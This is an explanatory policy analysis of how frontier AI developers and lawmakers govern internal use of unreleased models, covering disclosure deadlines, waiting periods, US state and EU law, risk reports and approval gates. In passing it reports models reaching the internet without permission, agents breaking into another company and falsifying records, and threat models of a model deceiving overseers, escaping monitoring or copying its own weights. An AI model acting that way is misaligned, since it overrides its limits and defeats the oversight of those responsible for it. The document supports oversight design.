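Anthropic published its risk analysis of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, 42 days after staff began using the model. Version 3.0 of its policy, in force in February, already contained a 30-day rule, and some readers thought Anthropic had broken it. The LessWrong forum post *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* examines two possible breaches.

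Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic had to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model posed "significant risks above and beyond" those of its public models. The policy didn't say when Anthropic had to make that determination. If it decided on the first day, the analysis was due in late March, but if it decided on or after about 8 March, an analysis published on 7 April was on time.

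It is also unclear whether the rule applied. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The rule probably applied if "significant" describes the increase over earlier models, since the model had new kinds of incident, but not if it describes the overall level of risk. The post's author asked Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's models, and its answer was that there was a strong case that the rule applied. The author was less convinced and called the question "iffy".

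According to the post, the case is stronger under a separate rule for public deployment, which allowed no 30-day delay. Many Project Glasswing launch partners had used Mythos Preview for weeks before 7 April. If giving them the model counted as public deployment, the analysis was late.

One commenter replied that "public deployment" naturally means that ordinary members of the public can use the model, which they couldn't. That is the more usual meaning, but Anthropic quoted its rule on publicly deployed models in the system card when explaining why it was publishing the analysis. It is hard to see why the rule would apply to a few dozen partners in April but not to the first partners in March.

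In a discussion started by joanv, a reader asked whether the model should have appeared even earlier, in Anthropic's 24 February Risk Report. Internal use apparently began the same day. Anthropic's likely defence is that it didn't yet know how risky the model was, which is consistent with its later admission.

The evidence doesn't establish a clear breach of the 30-day rule, but it shows that a company can learn about the risk late and still comply. The deadline depends on when the company makes its own determination, so a company that investigates slowly gets more time to publish than one that investigates at once. Version 3.4 still counts the 30 days from Anthropic's determination. Anthropic could fix this by deciding whether the rule covers a model before staff use it, and by counting the 30 days from the first day of use.

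### A fixed waiting period

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that lawmakers, rather than companies, set the minimum number of days between producing a model and using it internally. The minimum would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, since more capable models may have problems that take longer to find, such as those involving long tasks, memory or large groups of agents.

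The proposal applies to *checkpoints*, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training. For example, a developer saves a checkpoint on 1 March and sends its hash to an outside auditor. The hash identifies the weights without revealing them. The developer can test the checkpoint immediately but can't use it for other work until 11 March. If it saves a better checkpoint on 8 March, that one has to wait until 18 March.

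The rule would cover a family of models as soon as one of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete the wait. Models below a certain absolute level of capability would be exempt. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty.

There are three exceptions:

- The developer can use a checkpoint for safety testing during the wait.
- It can continue training the checkpoint.
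- In an emergency, the auditor can approve early use of one named checkpoint to deal with a specific incident, subject to later confirmation by the body that sets the rules.

annawang considered stopping further training as well but rejected the idea. Developers would have a reason to save fewer checkpoints for testing, and better training methods would pile up during the delay and could then cause a sudden jump in ability.

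The proposal's main strength is that an auditor can verify compliance by confirming that ten days have passed since the developer filed a hash, without having to argue about whether a model poses "significant" risks. Its main weakness is that this check doesn't measure the quality of the tests. A developer could run a dozen useful tests in one day, as Anthropic did, or run two poor ones and wait nine more days. Lawmakers would need to add a minimum set of tests, including long tasks in realistic tools.

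The exceptions also cover some of the most dangerous activity. The models that attacked real organisations in July 2026 were being tested at the time, and Mythos Preview reached the internet without permission during training. A wait before internal use would therefore need to be combined with strict containment during testing and training.

The wait could also delay safety improvements. Anthropic's most severe incidents involved early versions of Mythos Preview, and later training made the model safer. Under annawang's rule, each improved checkpoint would have to wait at least ten days while staff kept using the worse one. The emergency exception wouldn't help, because it allows early use of a checkpoint only to respond to a particular incident, not to replace a flawed model in everyday work. A shorter wait for checkpoints that are safer but no more capable would solve this, although the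 developer would have to prove that they are safer.

Anthropic soon adopted a version of the idea. Amodei, its chief executive, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve later ones. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the delay could grow over time. Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), includes speed limits on AI that improves itself among five principles for future laws. Anthropic has also put off the first round of training for its next model until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

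Anthropic's 14-day wait is longer than the one-day review of Mythos Preview, but it covers less than annawang's proposal, which applies to all internal work except safety testing. The wait doesn't cover an agent that tidies the company's billing code, because that work doesn't improve a future model, but such an agent can still delete the wrong files. The wait is also half the four weeks that the EU's code suggests for most tests.

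Amodei proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the industry, partly to slow the cycle in which each model helps to build the next. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the effect of such a wait in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project in which AI increasingly automates AI research. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep using the last AI model that completed its wait, which is only slightly behind the newest one.

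The estimate depends on a speculative model of future progress, so the exact figures mean little. The reasoning behind them is more convincing. If staff can do almost as much with the previous model, delaying internal use of the new one will do little to slow a race, but it will also do little harm to useful research. A delay is therefore easier to justify as time for testing than as a way to slow AI down.

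In November 2026, Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* proposed that companies instead use only publicly released models for their own AI research, so that outsiders can see how capable those models are. Between late February and late September, Anthropic's internal models were on average about five points ahead of its public ones on a capability index.

Under Brinton's rule, a company would have months of experience with a model's public use before using it to develop a successor, much as the insurer does before adopting a model. But Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities, so it would have had to choose between releasing a dangerous model and not using it for research. The rule would also give every company a reason to release models sooner. A company could get some of the same experience without that pressure by first giving a new model to staff outside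 AI research, with narrow permissions and no access to training code or safety tests.

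## What the law requires of models used only inside a company

None of the main laws on frontier models requires a company to get permission before its staff start using a new model. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to write down how they manage catastrophic risks and to report to the state. It is still unclear whether the European Union's AI Act covers a model used only inside the company that developed it.

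### Why legal duties usually start at release

Product-safety laws mostly apply when a company puts a product on the market. This works well for a product like a toaster, because the manufacturer finishes it before selling it, it can hurt very few people before it is sold, and an inspector can buy one in a shop. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) argues that AI laws have inherited similar assumptions, which fit a developer's internal models badly. Engineers may use a model for real work while they are still training it, the harm may come from inside the company, and an inspector cannot buy a copy.

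The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, would create a federal evaluation programme and forbid developers to deploy advanced models unless they take part. It defines "deploy" as giving access outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not cover purely internal use. The Department of Energy could request a developer's code and weights, but it would first have to know that the developer had a model worth examining. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could ignore the programme and run a powerful internal model for years without detection.

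### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), also defines "deploy" as making a model available to outsiders, but adds separate duties for internal use.

A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A *large frontier developer* also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The insurer hasn't trained such a model, so it has no duties under SB 53, regardless of how many of its staff use the coding agent.

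Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Among other things, the framework has to describe how the company:

- assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round oversight
- reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally"
- protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering

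A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

The company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries are confidential. According to a California Legislature analysis, lawmakers revising the bill removed internal assessments from the public disclosure rules and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

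The state doesn't approve a model before the company starts using it. The company has to describe some kind of internal review, but the law doesn't specify who should carry it out, which tests it should include or what result should prevent the model from being used. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million each time a company fails to follow its own framework. This makes the company's promises enforceable, but it also gives the company a reason to promise little, because a vague framework is harder to violate.

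The revenue threshold creates another gap. A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing may have too little revenue for the duties on internal use to apply, even though all its use is internal. It would still have to report serious incidents, because that duty applies to frontier developers of any size.

Those reports are due within 15 days of discovery. If someone could soon die or be badly hurt, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Three of the law's four kinds of "critical safety incident" require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, for example, they copied private code, but there were no reports of injuries or of damage anywhere near $1 billion.

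The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. It excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI's agents falsified some records in a test designed to measure hacking rather than deception, so the fourth kind might apply. But OpenAI could argue that such small falsifications didn't demonstrate a greater risk of catastrophe. Hundreds of agents can therefore attack another company without the developer clearly having to report it to the state.

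### New York and Illinois

Governor Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, but objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 bring it into line with California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's thresholds and almost the same words about internal use.

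Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three laws as very similar in scope and substance, except that Illinois requires outside audits. Illinois's rules on internal use are therefore probably close to those of the other two states.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
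| Summaries of internal risk | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule that the state accepts | Probably similar |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | A state body |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one has occurred | 72 hours in the bill that lawmakers passed |
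| Outside check | None | Registration of developers | Yearly independent audit |

The Illinois deadline comes from Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI*, which appeared before the governor signed the bill.

New York requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and to renew it at least every two years. The statement names the company, its owners and its contacts but contains nothing about any particular model, so the state can't use it to judge whether a model is safe enough to develop or use. A developer that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. That is $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company with this duty. Breaches of the main duties carry higher penalties, up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each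 later one.

New York's power to make rules may matter more, because neither New York nor California defines "extensively". A company can therefore argue that having 50 engineers use a model all day is still limited use. New York's office can adopt regulations and consider further reporting requirements, so it could define the term without a new statute.

Illinois will be the first state to make developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). An auditor could find that a company skipped a review its framework promised, but a company that promised only a weak review and carried it out could pass the audit.

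SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it. Congress hadn't passed such a law by July 2026, when Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) described the three state laws as essentially a national framework. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports a complaint at the Illinois signing that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation. California and New York can also let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's, if the federal one is at least roughly as strict.

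### Can a model that nobody sells be on the EU market?

A company that gets EU law wrong risks a much larger penalty. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

If a developer eventually releases a model in the EU, its duties also cover the time before release. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) explains that the Commission counts a model's life from its main pretraining run. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to assess the most serious risks throughout that life. They may continue to develop, use or sell a model only if they determine that those risks are acceptable, but no regulator has to agree first.

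It is harder to say whether the Act covers a model that its developer never releases. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out several routes to coverage. The most persuasive has four premises:

1. The Act applies to a provider that puts an AI system into service in the EU.
2. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for the provider's "own use in the Union".
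3. A developer that gives its Paris engineers an agent built on an unreleased model is supplying a system for its own use.
4. When a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.

If all four premises are true, the duties for general-purpose models apply to a model that nobody has ever sold.

The first two premises come directly from Articles 2 and 3. The third is plausible for engineers in Paris but weaker if all the engineers work in San Francisco. The Act also covers foreign systems whose output someone uses in the EU, so sending the agent's research results to Paris might be enough for the Act to apply. But that provision mentions only systems, not models, and Pistillo thinks it is unclear how strictly regulators will interpret "in the Union".

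The fourth premise is the easiest to attack. The articles on scope refer to placing a general-purpose model on the market, not to putting one into service. The premise comes from Recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, and courts can use a recital to interpret an article but not to override it. Pistillo replies that, without this reading, the Act would oddly cover weaker internal systems but not those built on the most capable models.

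Recital 97 also excludes models used for "purely internal processes" from the duties for models, if these processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. Pistillo mentions this exclusion only in a footnote. It clearly covers an agent that books the developer's meeting rooms, but not one that ranks the developer's job applicants, because the ranking affects their rights.

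An agent that writes code for the company's next commercial model is harder to classify. The company could argue that its engineers could do the same work by hand, so the agent is useful but not essential. This argument weakens as models do more of the work. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI generated about 90% of Anthropic's code.

Another way to bring internal models under the Act is to read "placing on the market" broadly. The Act defines this as making a model available for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. The Commission's guidelines list use for internal processes as one example. But this reading would remove most of the difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service, and Pistillo himself doubts that it fits the ordinary meaning of the words.

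#### The research exemption

Even if the Act generally covers internal use, Article 2(6) exempts a system or model if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which someone built it and put it into service. A frontier company could argue that this exemption covers an agent that runs AI experiments all day.

Pistillo thinks the exemption is narrow because the Act separately mentions "product-oriented" research, which loses its protection once the system is in service. The Act doesn't define scientific or product-oriented research, so Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals regulation. That regulation defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions and in small quantities, less than a tonne a year, and product-oriented research as work to develop a product or production process. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers train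 to misbehave so that they can study it, but not an agent that speeds up the training of the next commercial model.

The analogy is reasonable but not decisive. The EU's data-protection regulation calls for a broad reading of scientific research that includes technological development and privately funded work. If the Commission adopted that reading instead, much more AI research might qualify. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) concedes that the Commission could extend the exemption even to very large projects. The words "sole purpose" would still exclude a general model that also answers staff emails.

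Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system is on the market or in service. The exemption probably protects ordinary tests, but it creates a problem for incidents like the one at Hugging Face. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, notes that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in that incident. He warns companies not to assume that such models are outside the Act. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report the incident but that future ones may escape the duty. Both articles appeared in Lawfare, an online publication about law and security. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available to customers. The duty to report would be harder to establish if only an unreleased model carried out an attack during a test.

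An unreleased model that staff in the EU use for commercial work is probably covered, but no developer or regulator can be sure until the Commission or a court decides. Whether it is covered affects how much regulators learn about it. Under the code, a developer describes its general approach to safety in a framework, but it must give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on a particular model only when it places that model on the market. In that report, the developer describes how it has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

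The code also covers theft and sabotage by insiders or by the model, and sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting serious incidents. A company must assign responsibility for these risks. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

### Three gaps in the laws

Kwon and Casper group the weaknesses of these laws into three gaps. The first is *unclear scope*. For example, the EU has a research exemption, and the American states don't define "extensive use".

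The second is *static compliance*. The rules are written for products that change in distinct versions, but a company can alter an internal model every day. Suppose a developer assesses a coding agent in January, then in February fine-tunes it on the company's own code, gives it three new tools and connects it to other agents. If the developer counts each change as minor, it may never have to reassess the agent, even though by March the agent can do far more than it could in January. The EU's code helps by tying new assessments to changes in capability as well as to dates, but the developer still decides which changes are large enough to require one.

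Quarterly summaries can also arrive too late. For example, the 42 days between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and Anthropic's risk analysis could pass entirely between two summaries.

The third gap is *information asymmetry*, meaning that the company knows far more than the regulator. Public models produce evidence that the company doesn't control, such as complaints from users and tests by outside researchers, but internal models produce almost none. Regulators often have the power to demand documents, but they need to know which model to ask about, and they may need the documents to find that out. New York will learn from its register which companies to watch, but not which models those companies are running.

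California partly addresses this by protecting some whistleblowers. A frontier developer can't punish employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. But the protection doesn't cover every engineer or every concern, and lawmakers removed contractors from it.

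### One report for several regulators

The state laws require summaries but leave most of the contents to the developer. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, propose a single report that would satisfy California, New York and the EU's code. It covers two categories of threat:

- *Autonomous misbehaviour* means that a model takes harmful actions on its own initiative, such as sabotaging research or copying its own weights.
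- *Insider threats* are employees or contractors who misuse, steal or tamper with a model, perhaps on behalf of a foreign government.

For each category, the developer presents evidence about means, motive and opportunity. For example, a developer worried that a model might copy its own weights would report how well the model can hack (means), whether it tries to escape when monitoring appears to be off (motive), and whether its permissions give it access to the weights (opportunity).

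Delaney and colleagues expect that as models improve, companies will find it harder to argue that a model lacks the means. A company that can make that argument today may need good evidence about the model's motives next year. They therefore want evidence on all three, along with the best arguments against the company's own conclusion. They would put the part about insiders in a confidential annex for regulators, because a description of the company's defences would also help a dishonest employee.

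The developer would send a routine report every quarter, and a full report within 14 days whenever a new model or a serious incident significantly undermined its earlier safety argument. Counting from the first day of internal use, the full report for Mythos Preview would have been due on 10 March instead of 7 April. That is a clear improvement, although the model could still do a lot of damage in the first two weeks.

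The guide has two weaknesses. It excludes mistakes a model makes because a task is too difficult, although an agent that deletes the wrong files by accident can do as much damage as one that does so deliberately. It also judges an internal model by how much risk the model adds compared with AI systems that are already public. As with open-weight releases, this comparison can hide a large increase in risk over time.

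### The case for and against a stricter duty

A stricter law could require a developer to notify the state, or get its approval, before staff use a new frontier model extensively. Oversight before release has precedents. Kwon and Casper point out that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and that drug companies submit trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration before testing begins. Internal AI models also affect people outside the company, because developers use them to build the models they later release to the public.

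The main objection is that regulators would struggle to define what needs approval. An engineer who uses a model to fix real code also learns how well it works, so the same work can count as both use and testing. A narrow exemption for research would burden useful experiments, including safety experiments, while a broad one would let companies label almost anything as research. Companies also keep several variants of a model and change them often, so a regulator that had to approve each one would either cause long delays or stop reading the applications carefully.

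Lawmakers also don't yet know which rules work. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment by Ziosi, Singer and others, warns that rules made too early can entrench bad policies, while rules made too late can leave the public exposed to serious risks. The study supports SB 53 as a first step. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and the government checks what they say. This should give lawmakers better evidence for later rules.

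For internal use, however, California has so far relied more on trusting companies than on verifying what they report. The state receives summaries instead of the underlying test results, and SB 53 sets up no independent check on them. Ziosi and co-authors accept that California needs better ways to evaluate models and fuller information about serious incidents, and that it must prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Because the summaries are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether they have led any company to change its plans. The state's anonymised yearly reports on incidents are due from January 2027.

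The objections to a stricter duty apply much more strongly to requiring the state's approval than to requiring notice. A law could require the developer to tell the state, by the first day of extensive use, which version it is using, what that version can access and what the test results were. "Extensive" could mean, for example, use by more than 100 staff or any use with permission to change training code. The developer wouldn't have to wait for an answer, so its research would lose little time, and the state would know which model to ask about while there was still time to limit its use.

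## Approval: who decides, on what evidence

The laws on frontier models mostly require companies to describe and report their decisions, so someone inside the company still decides whether to use or release a model. An adopter such as the insurer usually doesn't need outside approval before it switches a tool on. How well an approval gate works therefore depends on who decides, what that person has read and whether they can refuse.

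### The power to refuse

An approver has the power to refuse. The insurer's head of security is an approver only if the coding agent stays off until she signs. If engineers can switch it on after sending her a memo, she has only been notified, even if the form has a box marked "approved by security". Companies and governments often use weaker arrangements that people mistake for approval.

| Arrangement | What the person or body can do | What happens if they do nothing |
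|---|---|---|
| Approval | Refuse, or set conditions | The model stays where it is |
| Power to reverse | Stop something that others have already decided | The model goes ahead |
| Review | Examine the evidence and criticise it | The model usually goes ahead |
| Consultation | Give an opinion before the decision | The model goes ahead |
| Notification | Learn of the decision and perhaps ask questions | The model goes ahead |
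| Disclosure | Read about the decision, like everyone else | The model goes ahead |

The last column gives the quickest test. California's emergency office is notified of internal risk through summaries. METR reviewed OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss but couldn't delay the release. These weaker arrangements can still change a decision, because a company may fear public criticism or a regulator's questions, but the company decides how much weight to give either.

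### What makes an approval real

Someone can have the power to refuse on paper and never be able to use it. In their guidance on banks' models, the Federal Reserve and the other US bank regulators describe a useful standard called *effective challenge*, which means critical analysis by objective experts who can get things changed. The challengers need three qualities:

- *Expertise*, so that they can tell a good test from a bad one.
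- *Independence*, so that they stay objective.
- *Standing*, meaning enough influence in the organisation to bring about changes.

Some expert testers felt uneasy about OpenAI's GPT-4o update, but the company went ahead because its quantitative results were good. The testers had expertise but too little standing to stop the release. A chief executive has that standing but may lack the other two qualities.

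The regulators care more about how rigorous a review is than about where the reviewers sit on the organisation chart. That is sensible for a small bank, but independence also affects how much a second or third approver adds. In Eslamimehr (2026), *SAGE*, a proposed design for controlling high-impact AI, there is a formula for several detectors that can all fail for the same reason. It works equally well for people. If three approvers each miss a serious flaw with probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*, and something misleads all of them at once with probability *g*, then the chance that all three miss it is at most

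*g* + (1 − *g*) × *a* × *b* × *c*

Suppose each of three approvers misses 10% of flaws. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 0.1% of flaws. But if they all rely on the same summary, written by the team that wants the release, and it leaves out 5% of flaws, all three will miss about 5.1%. Letting one approver read the raw test results would help much more than adding a fourth approver who reads the same summary.

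Effective challenge is weaker than approval because a challenger can influence a decision without having the final word. A real approval also needs evidence requirements that the organisation sets in advance, and a default of "no".

The insurer should decide what evidence it requires before the team runs any tests. Suppose an unsafe agent has a 20% chance of passing any one safety test by luck. If the insurer names a single test beforehand, the agent gets through 20% of the time. If the team runs five independent tests and presents the best result, the agent gets through 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67% of the time. This can happen without anyone lying, if the team finds reasons to discount the failed tests.

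Anthropic has a fair objection to fixing tests in advance. In the notes to the 2024 version of its safety policy, it explained that predefined tests may miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. Meta doesn't apply a fixed set of tests to every model either. A workable compromise is to fix the questions, the pass marks and a minimum set of tests in advance, then let anyone add tests but not drop any after seeing the results.

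If the default is "no", the model does not move to the next stage while the approver is ill, busy or undecided. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview had this default, because the model stayed off internal systems until research leaders lifted the block.

### Who decides at four frontier companies

The entries for OpenAI and Google DeepMind come from the 2025 versions of their frameworks.

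| Company | Who approves | Who else can stop the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, if the case leans heavily on competitors' risks |
| Meta | The Chief AI Officer, or possibly the Director of Alignment and Risk | The board has general oversight |
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | The board can reverse the decision |
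| Google DeepMind | An internal governance body | Not specified |

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report and any deployment or development plans that follow from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and helps choose its directors. The policy has no rule for disagreements between the two approvers. Either can probably block approval, but an officer who works for the chief executive may find that hard to do.

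The board and the trust must give explicit approval only when *marginal risk* plays a major role in the decision, meaning the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models already pose similar risks. Requiring more approval for this argument is wise, since every company in a race can use it at once. But the rule also gives executives a slight incentive to conclude that the absolute risk is low, because they can then decide without the approval they would need if they acknowledged that it is high and pointed to competitors.

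*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's assessment of the February version, suggests that Anthropic could require board approval before deploying any model above a certain capability level. That would remove the side effect, because the need for approval would depend on what a model can do instead of on how executives argue for it. It would also tie the board's decision to a particular model, which can arrive between two Risk Reports. The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves "relevant" deployment decisions, but the policy does not define which decisions are relevant.

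Meta's framework is inconsistent about who approves a model. The passage on deployment decisions lets either the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk approve it, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. The passage on accountability has the director carry out the process but requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for deployment. If the director wants to refuse, the officer can probably get the model approved under either passage, because the officer supervises the director. The director's independence therefore depends on the officer's goodwill, and if the officer also has to deliver new models on time, the officer has a reason to hurry the decision.

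Reports of rule-breaking at Meta go to its internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the director. An employee's complaint that the Chief AI Officer approved a model improperly would therefore go to that officer as well as the others, although it can be anonymous. Anthropic lets its staff choose who receives a report and sends complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to at least one board member, but it has no similar rule for complaints about the chief executive.

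At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence and makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can accept or reject. A board committee oversees safety and can reverse a decision by delaying a release, but it has to notice the problem and act in time. Google DeepMind comes closer to approval by a group, because a governance body must find the safety case adequate before the company releases a model that has reached one of its capability levels. An earlier version of its framework gave internal safety councils as examples of such bodies. A council is harder to pressure than one employee, but it is also harder to say who was responsible for a council's mistake.

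None of the four gives the final decision to someone outside the company's own leadership and governance bodies.

### Bing in India

An approver can be left out altogether, as allegedly happened in a 2022 trial. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint deployment safety board that was supposed to review new models for major risks before release. In June 2024 the New York Times reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said he had been told that Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India, using the unreleased GPT-4, without the board's approval.

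Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. It later acknowledged that Bing had mixed in some results from an early version of the model in small trials, and that the safety board hadn't reviewed the trials beforehand. Kokotajlo also said that the board did nothing to stop a wider rollout after it learned of the tests, but that claim is second-hand. Microsoft maintained that a predecessor of the board had reviewed and approved its first release based on GPT-4, in early 2023.

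Members of the public were reading the model's answers in Microsoft's small trial, so the trial was a real use and should have required its own approval. Microsoft could have argued that the trial wasn't a release, and an approval rule that applies only to "release" leaves room for that argument. A better rule would apply from the first outside user.

The board also seems to have had no practical means of refusing. Microsoft had access to the model and ran the search engine, so it could begin the trial without the board's knowledge. The trial was not supposed to go ahead without the board's approval, but nothing in Bing's software enforced that rule.

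### Approvers for an adopter

The insurer needs approvers for three gates: taking in a public base model, starting a pilot and rolling out a tool. The table below combines effective challenge from the bank guidance, the independent reviewer and the named person who accepts the risk from the US budget office's memorandum, PilotGate's rule about matching evidence to scope, and the Singapore framework's advice on permissions. None of these documents prescribes this exact division of roles.

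| Gate | Who approves | Who must also agree | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake of a public base model | Head of engineering | Security; a lawyer, for the licence | Matching hash, file scan, the developer's documentation and its gaps, baseline test, list of permitted uses |
| Limited pilot | Head of the department that will use the tool | Security; whoever is responsible for the data | Written limits, attempts to break each limit, stopping conditions, name of the person who can stop the pilot |
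| Rollout of low-risk uses, such as letters and notes | Head of the department | Security, once for the whole group of uses | Pilot results, a fact-checked sample, a place to report faults |
| Rollout of a tool that affects people's rights or changes live systems | The executive who will answer for the harm | A reviewer who didn't choose, build or pilot the tool | Pilot results that apply to the planned scope, planted errors, tests for unfair results or forbidden actions, a rehearsed way to switch the tool off |

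Final approval for an agent that repairs live systems might come from the head of customer service, who has to explain the outages, instead of the head of operations, who gains most from the agent.

Suppose the insurer decides before its pilot that programmers must catch all 59 of the flaws that testers plant in the agent's code, and they catch 57. The rollout is then refused. The head of engineering can propose a smaller rollout, or train the reviewers and run the test again with new flaws, but can't lower the pass mark at the same meeting, because the insurer should have decided whether 57 was good enough before anyone knew the score.

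A company with 12 employees probably has nobody who is both expert and independent. It could pay an outside specialist to examine the riskiest tool for a day. It should also keep its agents' permissions so narrow that a poor decision does little damage.

### Gates that software enforces

A written rule can't stop an engineer who hasn't read it, but software can. The usual method, *policy as code*, turns approval rules into instructions that a computer can check. At the insurer, it might work like this:

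1. An engineer asks to move a new version of the coding agent from the test system to the live one.
2. The release software calculates a hash of the model, its standing instructions and its permissions.
3. It looks for test results that match the hash and compares them with the pass marks.
4. It checks that the right people have signed.
5. If anything is missing, has failed or is out of date, the new version stays on the test system.

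Engineers call this arrangement *fail-closed* because a missing document blocks approval, just as a failed test does. It would have caught the common, honest mistake of testing one version and releasing another.

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of methods for putting responsible AI into practice. One design applies its rules at every stage from data preparation to live operation and stores the results as signed evidence. Another matches the checks to the risk, so a high-risk use needs fairness tests and human approval, while a low-risk use gets a lighter check. A third can quarantine a model already in use.

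Most of the studies that Nirujan and colleagues reviewed describe designs or prototypes, and few follow a gate through long use in a real company. The reviewers also found little work on how to assign responsibility to people or fit their decisions into the process. Choosing the studies took a lot of judgement. When two reviewers independently decided which full papers to include, their agreement scored only 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They settled the differences by discussion. Still, one of the larger studies is consistent with the review's findings: across 53,925 open-source projects, developers used simple tools for tracking experiments far more often than tools for checking models after deployment.

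Eslamimehr's design adds a *signed release manifest*, a single record of the test results, unresolved problems, risk limits, access controls, monitoring, rollback plan, approval and expiry date. Listing the unresolved problems is especially useful because the approver then signs for them too.

The approval ends on its expiry date unless someone renews it. If the record lasts 90 days and the live system checks it each morning, then without a renewal the agent stops on day 91.

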